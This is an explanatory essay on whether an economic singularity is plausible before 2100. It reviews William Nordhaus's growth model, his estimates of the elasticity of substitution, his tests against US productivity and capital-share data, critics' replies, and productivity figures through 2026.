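# Is an economic singularity before 2100 plausible when productivity growth is slow and the capital share rises slowly?

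## The question and the two arguments

An economic singularity is a point after which output grows far faster than any rate on record. The idea comes from computing, where several writers have expected machines to overtake human intelligence and then design their own successors. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, tested it against national statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He built a growth model in which a singularity can occur, identified the economic measures that should change as one approaches, and checked them in American data. He concluded that the singularity is not near, and his extrapolations put it around 2100 or later. Critics answer that these measures would look much the same until shortly before a singularity began, so decades of unremarkable figures would be weak evidence against one.

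Answering the question requires knowing how productivity and incomes have been changing, and how they would have been changing if a singularity were approaching. The second is harder to determine.

### The economic quantities

Output is the value, at constant prices, of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. The usual measure is gross domestic product for a country and gross world product for the world. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making foundation, explains gross world product as the number of people multiplied by their average income. If population rises by 1% and average income by 2%, gross world product grows by about 3%.

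Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 100 loaves in ten hours of work has a labour productivity of ten loaves an hour. If it makes 102 loaves in ten hours the next year, its labour productivity has grown by 2%. This figure doesn't show why the bakery improved, and the owner may simply have bought a second oven.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to exclude the effect of the second oven. Economists calculate TFP growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting what the growth of measured labour and capital can explain, with each input weighted by its share of income. Suppose the bakery's output grows by 3%, its hours by 1% and its equipment by 2%, and that 60% of its income goes to labour and 40% to capital. The inputs then explain 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 percentage points of the growth, and TFP has grown by the remaining 1.6%. Nordhaus's 2015 paper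 also calls TFP multifactor productivity, which was the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' name for it at the time.

The weights in that sum are factor shares. If workers receive 60 of every 100 dollars of income as wages and benefits, the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%. Nordhaus counts all income other than labour compensation as capital income, so it includes depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed as well as profits.

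A change in a share is measured in percentage points. A capital share that goes from 40% to 40.5% has risen by half a percentage point, which is 1.25 percent of its earlier value. Nordhaus writes the recent trend in the capital share as "+0.47% per year" and means percentage points. At that pace, a share of 40% reaches 80% in about 85 years. If it grew by 0.47 percent of its value each year, it would take about 148 years.

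### How fast is a singularity?

Nordhaus dates the singularity to the time when economic growth crosses 20% a year. An economy growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, while one growing 20% a year doubles in just under four. Between 2026 and 2100, the 2% economy would grow to a little more than four times its size, which the 20% economy would do in eight years.

Forecasters of AI often use a higher threshold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against such growth, requires gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in about two years and eight months. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a catastrophe cut world output by 40% and output then rebounded by 35%, the rebound would not count, because output would still be below where it started.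 Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* cites a looser standard, Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that drives gross world product to grow by roughly 20–30% a year, about ten times the current rate. On a path like the one Nordhaus simulates, growth would rise from 20% to 30% within a decade, so the choice of threshold matters less for his argument than it might seem.

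Some older writing defines a singularity without giving a number. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* describes it as "a period of extremely rapid growth" and gives doubling times for comparison. Over the last few centuries, population doubled about every 70 years and consumption per head about every 35, while computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century. Doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year, and the speculation was that the whole economy might grow roughly as fast as computing power had.

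The mathematical definition of a singularity is stricter than any of these, since it requires a quantity to become infinite at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level of output, meets this definition in theory. In Nordhaus's model, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite in every year. A real economy cannot produce an infinite amount of anything, so an infinity in a formula is mainly a sign that the formula stops applying before that date.

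Accelerating growth is different from accelerated growth. Growth is accelerating while the rate itself keeps rising, say from 2% to 3% to 5% to 9%. Growth has accelerated if the rate moved from 2% to 20% and then stayed there, which is ordinary exponential growth at a higher rate. Either path can cross Nordhaus's threshold. If the growth rate climbs gradually, it has to pass through 4% and 8% on its way to 20%, and observers would notice, whereas a sudden jump might come without that warning.

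### From von Neumann to Nordhaus

Nordhaus traces the word "singularity" to a 1958 tribute by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam to his colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Irving Good, also a mathematician, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Both passages are about technology, and neither mentions national income.

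Herbert Simon, a computing pioneer and economist, did consider national income, and in the same year. He believed that computers would eventually do anything a person can do, but expected only a continuing, "not greatly accelerated", rise in productivity. As Nordhaus reconstructs his reasoning, capital can be supplied in any amount at a nearly constant interest rate while labour is limited, so almost all the gains would go to wages. Simon assumed a roughly constant capital share, which Nordhaus regards as the mistake. If machines can do everything that workers do, the capital share need not stay constant, and productivity would probably accelerate greatly.

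Growth theorists later came across explosive growth from another side. In models where knowledge is itself a product, and where extra resources for invention bring more than proportionate returns, the growth rate tends to infinity. Nordhaus reports that economists working with data never took this result seriously. They disliked the assumption that invention does not run into diminishing returns, and they could see that productivity growth had not accelerated. (The second reason is already a short version of the sceptical argument.)

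Nordhaus contributed a set of tests. He wrote in 2015 that his paper was not a tract for or against the singularity, and he hoped others would use the tests to keep a running scoreboard. Nordhaus (2017) revised the paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, changing the list of tests somewhat but keeping the 20% threshold and the verdict. Nordhaus (2021) is the version published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* under the same title.

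### The sceptical argument

Nordhaus does not set his case out as a list of premises. The argument that people draw from his paper can be put like this:

1. An approaching singularity has visible economic precursors.
2. These precursors would appear decades before the singularity.
3. Productivity growth, which should be accelerating, is not.
4. The capital share, which should be climbing towards 100%, is rising too slowly to get near it this century.
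5. Therefore a singularity before 2100 is unlikely.

The precursors come from the model. If information capital (computers, software and the like) readily replaces other inputs as it gets cheaper, its owners receive a growing share of income while economic growth speeds up. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share passes 80%, and the process takes about 70 years. He therefore writes that the displacement of labour "will flash warning signals", which would give people time to think about how to live with it.

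Like the sceptics, Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of a coming singularity, evidently expected it to have precursors in the growth figures. He argued that the American economy was capable of growing by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* takes him to imply that growth should have met or exceeded that rate from about 2002, and finds little support for this in the quarterly figures up to 2024. Kurzweil's prediction may simply have been wrong about the date.

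Nordhaus finds that US TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and has since slowed, to about 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014. He also finds that the capital share is rising, as a singularity would require. At 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on which years the regression includes. In his summary table, he rounds the time until then to 100 years.

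Flat productivity rules out a singularity only for the period in which productivity should already be accelerating if one were coming. If the acceleration should start thirty years ahead, flat productivity in 2026 excludes a singularity before about 2056 but leaves the rest of the century open. To rule one out in the remaining years, the sceptic has to rely on the capital share and assume that it will keep rising at its recent pace for most of a century. Nordhaus himself calls this kind of projection "a primitive exercise".

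The conclusion is also stronger than what Nordhaus wrote. In 2015 he called his verdict tentative and based on trends to date, and he gives no probability for it in either draft. A central date of 2100, taken alone, makes an earlier date about as plausible as a later one. The estimate moves later because most of his other tests failed outright. Readers have suggested quite different probabilities, both of which could be called "unlikely". In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who posted the paper took "not near" to mean "not before 2100" and guessed that Nordhaus would put the chance of an earlier date at no more than about 10%. A commenter who accepted that the economic findings were evidence thought that, on such arguments alone, the chance was probably below 50%, with a meaningful probability of a singularity soon.

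### The reply

The best-known form of the reply is a comment on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, in a thread named after the paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* The commenter objects that Nordhaus relies on historical macroeconomic data, whereas the central feature of a singularity is intelligence that improves itself extremely fast once it crosses a threshold. The commenter argues that this effect is "almost by definition invisible in present data", and that strange changes would happen and appear in the statistics only after the threshold was crossed.

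Someone who argues this way can accept everything Nordhaus reports about productivity and the capital share. They reject premise 1, that there are visible precursors, and therefore premise 2 as well. But a critic needs to reject only premise 2, by saying that the signs will come but only a few years ahead. The comment that opens the thread is milder still. Its writer would not expect current trends outside AI to be very informative, but there could still be plenty of warning in the performance of AI systems rather than in the national accounts.

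The LessWrong comment is partly unfair to the paper. The commenter wants an economic analysis that models how far different inputs can substitute for one another, and Nordhaus's model does this. He chose his data series because the model predicts how they should move. "By definition" is also too strong, even with the "almost", because growth of 20% a year could follow any sort of decade. Whether the data change before the break depends on what causes it.

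The commenter has a point here, because Nordhaus's model leaves out the cause that Good described, machines designing better machines. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, observes that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus himself distinguishes his mechanism, the substitution of information for labour, from those in which knowledge produces more knowledge. His negative results therefore weigh most heavily against a singularity that comes about through gradual substitution. A sceptic can still respond that machines able to do all of research would first be able to do some of it, along with much other paid work, and that this should be visible. The dispute is then about how sharp the threshold is.

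Critics also tend to confuse two claims of quite different strength. The weaker claim is that flat productivity is about as likely with a singularity coming as without one, so observing it should not change anyone's estimate. The stronger claim is that we should expect stagnation before a singularity. If this means only that stagnation is compatible with a coming singularity, it adds nothing to the weaker claim. If it means that stagnation is more likely when a singularity is coming than when it is not, then flat data would be evidence for a singularity, and anyone who holds this view should become more doubtful of one when productivity picks up, which few people seem willing to accept.

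In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, the commenter who gave the figure below 50% expects stagnation to continue, arguing that periods of acceleration and stagnation both tend to persist and that the economy has been stagnant for about 40 years. The commenter takes this as a reason to push the expected date back by at least 20 to 40 years, which is the opposite of the stronger claim.

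## How substitution between capital and labour can produce accelerating growth

Growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though computers improve by the same percentage every year. One reason is that firms use more and more computers relative to workers, so the input that improves quickly makes up a growing share of all inputs. Another is that the economy makes its own computers. As they improve, output rises relative to the number of computers in use, so saving a constant fraction of output makes that number grow faster and faster.

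### The model

In the 2017 draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus starts from a standard growth model and makes all technical progress capital-augmenting. Output, Y, depends on two inputs. One is labour, L, which grows at a constant rate n. The other is information capital. K is its quantity and A its quality, so that a thousand computers with A = 2 count as two thousand of the original kind. The product AK is effective capital:

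Y = F(AK, L)

People save a constant fraction s of output and invest it, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year:

annual change in K = sY − δK

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, sY/K − δ. The growth rate of output, g(Y), is then a weighted average of the growth of effective capital and the growth of labour. If quality improves at a constant rate h, and α is the weight on capital,

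g(Y) = α(h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − α)n

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. Under perfect competition, where each input earns what it adds to output, α equals the capital share. Suppose labour is constant, the quality of capital improves by 10% a year and its quantity grows by 2% a year. Output then grows by 0.4 × 12 = 4.8% a year if α is 0.4, and by 9.6% if α is 0.8. So growth accelerates if α rises, and whether α rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

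The elasticity describes how far firms shift towards an input as it becomes relatively cheaper. If effective capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms raise the ratio of effective capital to labour by σ%. When σ is 1.25, the quantity rises by more than the price falls, so capital earns more relative to labour. When σ is 0.7, the quantity rises by less and capital earns relatively less, however good the machines have become. If σ is constant, the relation is

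capital share ÷ labour share = a constant × (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The exponent is negative when σ is below one, zero when σ equals one and positive when σ is above one. Effective capital per worker keeps growing in all three cases, but the results differ greatly.

### Below one, at one and above one

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, capital's share of income shrinks towards zero as machines become plentiful, and output ends up growing no faster than labour. A bakery with one baker, for example, can use only so many ovens. However much effective capital is added, output per worker cannot pass a ceiling, which is about 3.3 times its starting level if capital starts with 40% of income and the elasticity is 0.7. Nordhaus concludes that in this case rapid progress in information technology "will eventually be irrelevant to the economy".

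At exactly one (economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case), the capital share never changes. Output and capital settle into growing at the same rate g, so the growth equation becomes g = α(h + g) + (1 − α)n, and solving it gives

g = n + αh/(1 − α)

With α at 0.4, h at 10% and constant labour, growth is 6.7% a year. That is very fast for a rich country, but the rate does not rise over time.

Above one, capital's share climbs towards 100%. As it does so, labour matters less and less, and output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK, where c is a constant. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, is then cA, which grows at the rate h. Substituting this into the growth equation gives

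g(Y) = h + scA − δ

Since A keeps growing, so does the growth rate. Suppose that capital already receives nearly all income and each unit of it produces half a unit of output a year. Suppose also that people save 20% of their income, 5% of capital wears out each year and quality improves by 10% a year. Before wear, saving adds 10% to the capital stock each year, so output grows by 10 + 10 − 5 = 15%. About seven years later, quality has doubled and each unit of capital produces a whole unit of output, so growth is 10 + 20 − 5 = 25%. Growth reaches 45% after another seven years and 85% seven years after that.

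Besides an elasticity of substitution above one, accelerating growth requires that the economy produce its own capital and that this capital keep improving. If the quantity of capital were fixed, like land, growth would level off at h, or 10% a year. If quality stopped improving, saving would still add to the stock of machines, but growth would settle at a constant rate. When both conditions hold, growth accelerates because each year's output pays for more machines and every machine is better than it was the year before.

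### The simulation and its timing

Nordhaus found the result so surprising that he ran a simulation to make sure it was neither a mistake nor "a possibility for distant millennia". He held labour constant, let the quality of capital rise by 10% a year and set the elasticity of substitution at 1.25. In this simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the capital share passes 80%, and it "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

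Wages also accelerate, growing by 200% a year by year 80, even though labour's share of income is approaching zero. This is possible because, when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is constant, wages grow 1/σ times as fast as output per worker, or 0.8 times as fast when σ is 1.25. Workers therefore get richer quickly while falling steadily further behind the owners of capital. The result is less reassuring when substitution is easier. A worker whom a machine can replace completely can earn no more than the machine costs, and in the model that cost keeps falling. Nordhaus considers a version in which this is true of unskilled workers but not skilled ones. Unskilled wages fall along with the price of capital, while skilled wages rise rapidly.

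How long all this takes depends heavily on the elasticity. For the capital share to go from 40% to 80%, capital's income must rise from two-thirds of labour's income to four times labour's income, a sixfold increase in the ratio. The share formula gives the growth in effective capital that this requires:

| Elasticity | Effective capital per worker must rise | Output per worker rises | Years, if effective capital per worker grows by 12% a year |
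|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 363 million times | 177,000 times | 174 |
| 1.25 | 7,776 times | 243 times | 79 |
| 1.5 | 216 times | 27 times | 47 |
| 2 | 36 times | 9 times | 32 |

The last column leaves out the feedback from output to investment. In the full model, the growth of effective capital accelerates, so the waits are shorter. But the order of the rows would not change, and lowering the elasticity from 1.25 to 1.1 more than doubles the wait. Slower improvement in the quality of capital also delays the singularity. Nordhaus notes that the outcome is the same as long as effective capital grows faster than labour, but that slower growth lengthens the time "greatly".

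The timing also depends on the starting point. Nordhaus gives the three assumptions above in the text but leaves the saving rate, depreciation rate and initial capital share to a spreadsheet, which he deposited with the other replication files in *Data and Code for* (2021). In the model, K is information capital alone, and L includes every other input, even ordinary buildings and machinery. The share that must reach 80% is therefore the share of income earned by computers, software and the like. But when he applies the model to American data, he uses the income of all capital, which is already about 40% of the total, and the text doesn't address this mismatch.

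Information capital cannot be treated as the same thing as total capital, because if capital earned 40% of income and all of it improved by 10% a year, the economy would grow by at least 4% a year even without additional capital. The American economy grows more slowly than that. If information capital started with 10% of income, then at an elasticity of 1.25 its effective quantity, relative to all other inputs, would have to rise by a factor of about 60 million for its share to reach 80%. That puts the singularity further away than the 70 years of the simulation. The total capital share is also a poor measure of how close the economy is to a singularity, since it can change for reasons unrelated to computers.

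In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, the commenter who broadly accepted Nordhaus's findings objected to this part of the model. He did not believe that physical capital would keep growing slowly while information capital had a very high share, though he doubted that the problem affected the overall conclusion. The objection is reasonable because machines that could do every kind of work could also build factories and other machines, so physical capital would grow fast too.

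L also includes energy and raw materials, and better software can't increase their supply. Nordhaus answers that, in theory, the amount of them needed per unit of output can fall as fast as output rises. His example is the ENIAC, an early computer that needed about 55 watts for each operation per second. A desktop computer of the 2010s used about 75 watts for ten trillion operations per second, reducing the energy needed per operation by a factor of roughly ten trillion. This is good evidence about computing but much weaker evidence about smelting steel or moving freight, where nothing comparable has happened. The model requires information to replace energy across the whole economy.

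Nordhaus writes that the rate of return on capital and real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerates towards the singularity, but this seems to conflict with his own equations. In the model, the return on a unit of capital before depreciation is αY/K. When the elasticity is above one, both α and Y/K eventually rise, so the return should rise too. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project that follows indicators of automation-driven growth, predicts that interest rates would rise greatly during such a transition, which fits the equations better.

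### Why demand alone cannot do it

Substitution can also happen among the things people buy. The economist William Baumol described the pessimistic case, known as the cost disease. A live concert takes as many hours of playing as it did a century ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying nearly as many concerts, a growing share of spending goes to activities whose productivity hardly improves, and average growth slows.

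Nordhaus calls the opposite case "Baumol's cost euphoria". In a simple example, firms make two products, information and handicrafts, from a single input that grows at a given rate. Productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, so information becomes cheaper relative to handicrafts. If the elasticity of substitution between the two in consumption is 1.25, the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts rises by (1.25 − 1) × 10 = 2.5% a year. Nordhaus applies this to computers, which made up about 2.0% of consumer spending in 2000 and were falling in price by about 10% a year relative to other goods. The formula predicts a share of about 2.6% a decade later, almost exactly the actual figure. The shift added 0.06 percentage points to the annual growth of consumption.

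Even if this shift in spending continued for ever, it would not produce a singularity. Consumption growth is an average of growth in the two products, so it cannot exceed the growth of the faster one. As information takes over spending, consumption growth approaches 10% a year and stays there. The shift lacks the loop in production, where better machines raise output and the extra output is invested in more machines. In the 2015 paper, Nordhaus wrote that a singularity could arise from either the demand side or the supply side. By 2017 he had withdrawn this claim and reserved the word for unbounded growth, which only substitution in production can give.

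American spending has not clearly shifted towards the products whose prices fall fastest. Nordhaus compared changes in price and in spending for up to 89 categories of consumption since 1929. On average, the categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Between 1990 and 2013 the relation was reversed, but not statistically significant. For a group of well-measured products covering about a third of GDP, he estimated that the shift in spending slowed growth by 0.098 percentage points a year with petrol included and 0.015 without it. Much of the small effect in that group therefore comes from drivers who keep buying petrol when its price rises.

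### Estimates of the elasticity

The production-side argument depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, which economists have not settled. Nordhaus reviews their estimates in an appendix to the 2017 draft. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, who introduced the constant-elasticity formula in 1961, generally found values below one. Ernst Berndt's 1976 estimates clustered around 1.2. Robert Chirinko surveyed the field in 2008 and judged that the weight of the evidence favoured a value below one. In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who documented a worldwide fall in labour's share of about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012, put the elasticity at about 1.25. That same year, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval used micro data to estimate a value of 0.7 for American manufacturing.

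The 1.25 in Nordhaus's simulation is thus at the high end of this range. He presents the simulation as an illustration of the dynamics. It shows what happens if substitution is easy, but it is not evidence that substitution is that easy.

Nordhaus made his own estimates for the American non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2014. He asked how the ratio of capital's share to labour's share had moved as capital per worker grew. The answer depends on whether he allows for a steady trend in technology that favours one of the two inputs:

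| Period | Elasticity without a trend | Elasticity with a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

The trend matters because two different histories fit the same figures on shares and quantities. Capital per worker has risen a great deal, yet capital's share has not collapsed. This could be because machines replace workers fairly easily, or because they replace workers with difficulty but technology has made each worker more effective. More effective workers amount to a larger supply of labour, and when substitution is difficult, an input's share falls as it becomes more plentiful. Correcting the regressions for errors that persist from year to year gives similar estimates with wider margins of error, most of which include one. Nordhaus concludes that the elasticity is somewhere near one and that on this question "the data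 speak softly if at all".

His higher estimates also rest on an assumption that conflicts with the model. They leave out the trend, which amounts to assuming that technology has favoured neither input, while the simulation assumes that all progress augments capital, by 10% a year. The mismatch is smaller to the extent that official statistics already count a better computer as more capital. Anyone who assumes such progress should allow for a trend, and every estimate with a trend is below one. Even if the estimate of 1.08 is right, the singularity would be very far off. By the same arithmetic as in the table of waiting times, the capital share would take about 220 years to rise from 40% to 80%, before allowing for the feedback to investment.

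There is much less evidence about information capital. Nordhaus found one major study, by Dewan and Min in 1997, which estimated an elasticity slightly above one, but too imprecisely to distinguish it from one. He also calculated his own elasticities by comparing the fall in each type of capital's price with the change in its share of the capital stock. For information-processing equipment he obtained 1.57 from 1929 to 2015. But for computers the figure was 1.33 between 1965 and 1989, 1.05 in the 1990s and only 0.60 after 2000, when computers continued to get cheaper and their share of the capital stock fell. The figure for software stayed above one, at 1.25 after 2000. Nordhaus's figures measure how readily firms substitute computers for other kinds of capital, but the singularity depends on how readily they substitute computers for people.

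### Machines that can do all the work

All these estimates describe machines that did part of the work while people did the rest. The singularity, as computer scientists describe it, involves machines that can do all of it, and there are good reasons to doubt that the old elasticity would still apply. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft crew. When the number of pilots goes from two to one, output per pilot doubles. When it goes from one to none, as in a drone, output per pilot becomes infinite. Someone who had studied only the first change could not predict the second.

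Lightning calculators are a small-scale historical example. These were people in the nineteenth century who could add several columns of figures at once, a rare skill that was in demand until mechanical calculators eliminated the occupation around 1900. An economist who had measured how offices in the 1870s substituted between clerks and equipment would have learned very little about this change, because those offices did not yet have mechanical calculators.

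The formula has the same difficulty. With an elasticity of 1.25, effective capital per worker must increase 7,776-fold for the capital share to reach 80%. No historical data cover an economy-wide change of that size. Holding the elasticity constant throughout is a convenience, and Nordhaus says there is no reason why it should be constant over time.

The ease of replacing labour with capital could fall as well as rise. The tasks that are easiest to automate tend to go first, and those that remain may be harder to automate. Nordhaus discusses the framework of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation removes tasks from people while innovation creates new ones that people do better. He writes that by the time AI has mastered the tasks of 2016, the economy will have a new list. He answers that sufficiently intelligent machines would take over the job of automating tasks and do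 it faster than new tasks appear. He calls this highly speculative, and his equations use a different mechanism.

Low past elasticities are therefore fairly good evidence that more and better computers of the familiar kind will not bring about a singularity, but weak evidence about machines that could replace people completely. A sceptic can still argue that machines will take over work gradually, so the measured elasticity should rise well before machines can do everything. Nordhaus's estimates are higher after 1965 than before it, with or without the trend, so the elasticity may be rising slowly. However, the margins of error are wide, and the more recent figures for computers point the other way.

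### What the model predicts and how it fared

If the elasticity of substitution is above one and the quality of capital keeps improving, productivity growth should accelerate and the capital share should rise. The price of capital goods should fall faster and faster relative to wages. Information capital should make up a growing share of the capital stock, and effective capital, meaning capital measured by what it can do, should grow faster than output. With an elasticity of 1.25, effective capital per unit of output rises 32-fold as the capital share goes from 40% to 80%. Wage growth should accelerate too, unless substitution is so easy that wages barely rise with output.

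Nordhaus checked these predictions in 2015 and revised the list in 2017:

| Test | 2015 version | 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers shift spending towards fast-improving products | Negative | Not in the count |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | Not in the count | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Negative | Negative |
| Capital share rises | Positive, 100 years away (± 20) | Positive, 100 years away (± 20) |
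| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | Negative | Dropped |
| Capital–output ratio rises at an increasing pace | Negative | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, more than 100 years away | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| Wage growth rises | Negative | Dropped |
| Productivity accelerates outside information technology, a sign of unmeasured progress | Not in the count | Negative |
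| Total | Seven tests: five negative, two positive | Six tests: four negative or ambiguous, two weakly positive |

The most important change is that in 2017 Nordhaus tested whether the elasticity is above one, which his 2015 simulation had assumed. He also added a final test in response to people in the technology industry who say that official statistics miss much of what computers do. If firms were getting better information technology than the statistics record, their productivity should appear to be accelerating, and Nordhaus found no broad sign of this.

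The tests are not independent, because most of them follow from the same few equations, so counting verdicts makes the evidence look more varied than it is. One wrong assumption could make most of them fail together. Within the model, it is also odd for some of them to succeed without the others. With an elasticity of 1.25 and a capital share of 40%, the share can rise by 0.47 percentage points a year only if output per worker grows by about 3.9% a year and wages by about 3.1%. In Nordhaus's figures, real wages in the whole economy rose by 1.1% a year between 2000 and 2013. So either substitution is much easier than he assumed, or the capital share has been rising for some other reason. If there is another reason, the one hundred years remaining on the capital-share test is not really an estimate of the time to a singularity.

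The 2021 article keeps the structure of the 2017 draft. Its six indicators, as listed by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, begin with the ease of replacing labour with capital and follow the order of the 2017 tests. Nordhaus is again cautious in the introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), where he calls it a "tentative conclusion" that the singularity is not near and says that the tests can give early warning of one. The Stanford project has in effect taken up the running scoreboard he hoped for in 2015. It grades the evidence from each indicator by fixed rules, records the grades over time and uses several indicators so that no single one is decisive. Its makers say the indicators are consistent with a takeoff but do not prove that one is coming.

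Robin Hanson, an economist who has written his own models of growth with machine intelligence, concluded from the 2015 version that the model had failed. In his post *Failed Singularity Model*, he counts six predictions and finds that the data reject four, which agrees with Nordhaus's table if the test of consumer spending is left out. He also argues that the best estimates of the elasticity are below one. Nordhaus's conclusion two years later was less firm, but if Hanson is right, the model doesn't produce a singularity and the other tests hardly matter.

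Hanson did not conclude that a singularity is impossible. He wrote that this was "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity", praised it as a standard for later work, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model that fits the data better. In the comments, readers argued about whether the value of a calculation could halve every year. One thought it could, unless faster computing helped overcome physical and other hard limits on the economy. His question was in effect whether the elasticity of substitution is above one. If the quantity of computing doubles relative to everything else and its relative value falls by more than half, computing earns a shrinking share of income, and its growth matters less and less to the economy.

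## What slow productivity growth shows

Slow productivity growth is evidence against a singularity only in years when an approaching singularity would have accelerated growth. Neither one year of fast growth nor a high but steady rate is strong evidence that one is approaching.

### How much acceleration to look for

The growth equation and the share formula from the previous section show how large the rise should be. Suppose that the number of workers is constant and that effective information capital grows by 12% a year. Productivity growth is then 12% multiplied by the weight on information capital, and it rises as the weight rises:

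| Starting share of information capital | Elasticity | Productivity growth at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Years until the share is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 158 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 63 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 6.8% | 79 |

Like the earlier table of waiting times, this one leaves out the feedback from output to investment, so growth in the full model would rise faster. It also leaves out all progress that doesn't come from information capital.

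In the first row, productivity growth rises by about 0.3 percentage points in a decade, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. But the singularity in that row is more than 150 years away, so failing to detect the rise doesn't undermine scepticism about a singularity this century. The third row doesn't describe the American economy, which grows far more slowly than 4.8% a year.

The second row is the difficult one for the sceptic, because growth starts at an ordinary 1.2% and is still only 2% ten years later, yet information capital takes 80% of income by about 2090. That row assumes an elasticity of 2, well above the economy-wide estimates that Nordhaus collected. Even in this row, growth passes 3% within twenty years. If a singularity comes through substitution, then, growth could look ordinary for a decade or two during its approach, but hardly for half a century.

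### The record to 2014

Nordhaus reported in 2015 that American TFP had grown by an average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with no acceleration after 1990. The 2017 draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* gives a longer record, combining estimates by the economist Robert Gordon with a series that Nordhaus compiled. In that record, growth by decade from 1890 rose to a peak in the 1950s and then fell.

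Productivity growth that follows an upside-down U rises before it falls, so the test can give a false positive. An economist who applied it in 1960 would have recorded one, because productivity growth had risen since the late nineteenth century. Nordhaus calls rising productivity growth the most important implication of the model, but concedes that it is not a strong diagnostic, because a rise "could come from other sources".

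The later slowdown began before the Great Recession, so the financial crisis was not its only cause. John Fernald and his co-authors found this in a paper for a Cato Institute collection, and Dale Jorgenson and his colleagues found the same. The TFP series Fernald developed at the San Francisco Fed corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, which removes much of the effect of a recession. Both groups expected the slowdown to last. American GDP per person grew by 1.96% a year between 1870 and 2010. Fernald's group projected growth of about 1.4%, and Jorgenson's expected roughly half the historical pace over the following decade.

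The slowdown extended beyond the United States. A commentary in The Japan Times (2015) put global TFP growth at 1% a year from 1996 to 2006, 0.5% from 2007 to 2012, and essentially zero in 2014 for the third year running. Because the global figure combines rich and poor countries, it can't show how much the most advanced economies had slowed. But it makes it unlikely that productivity growth was accelerating sharply somewhere outside the United States.

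### The pickup since 2023

American productivity growth has since improved. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the latest official figures, which show that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This difference matters for living standards because, over thirty years, annual growth of 1.5% raises output per hour by 56%, while 2.2% raises it by 92%.

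The 3.6% in the headline is an annual rate. Productivity rose by about 0.9% in three months, and statisticians calculate what that would come to if it continued for a year. This also multiplies errors by about four. If they overstate a quarter's growth in hours by 0.25 percentage points, their estimate of annualized productivity growth will be about one percentage point too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 1.4% for the second quarter of 2026, and three months later the estimate was 2.1%. In the third quarter of 2025, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year before.

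Some revisions change the longer averages too. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, but did not change its estimates of output. Together with growth in the fourth quarter, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. Nearly a third of the improvement over the previous business cycle appeared in this single release.

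The recent figures don't look like the start of a sustained acceleration. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the pickup to the start of 2023 and puts growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, in the Polish financial daily Parkiet, gives revised annual figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. Growth over the latest four quarters was 2.1%, so it has been falling since 2024, while AI systems have improved quickly.

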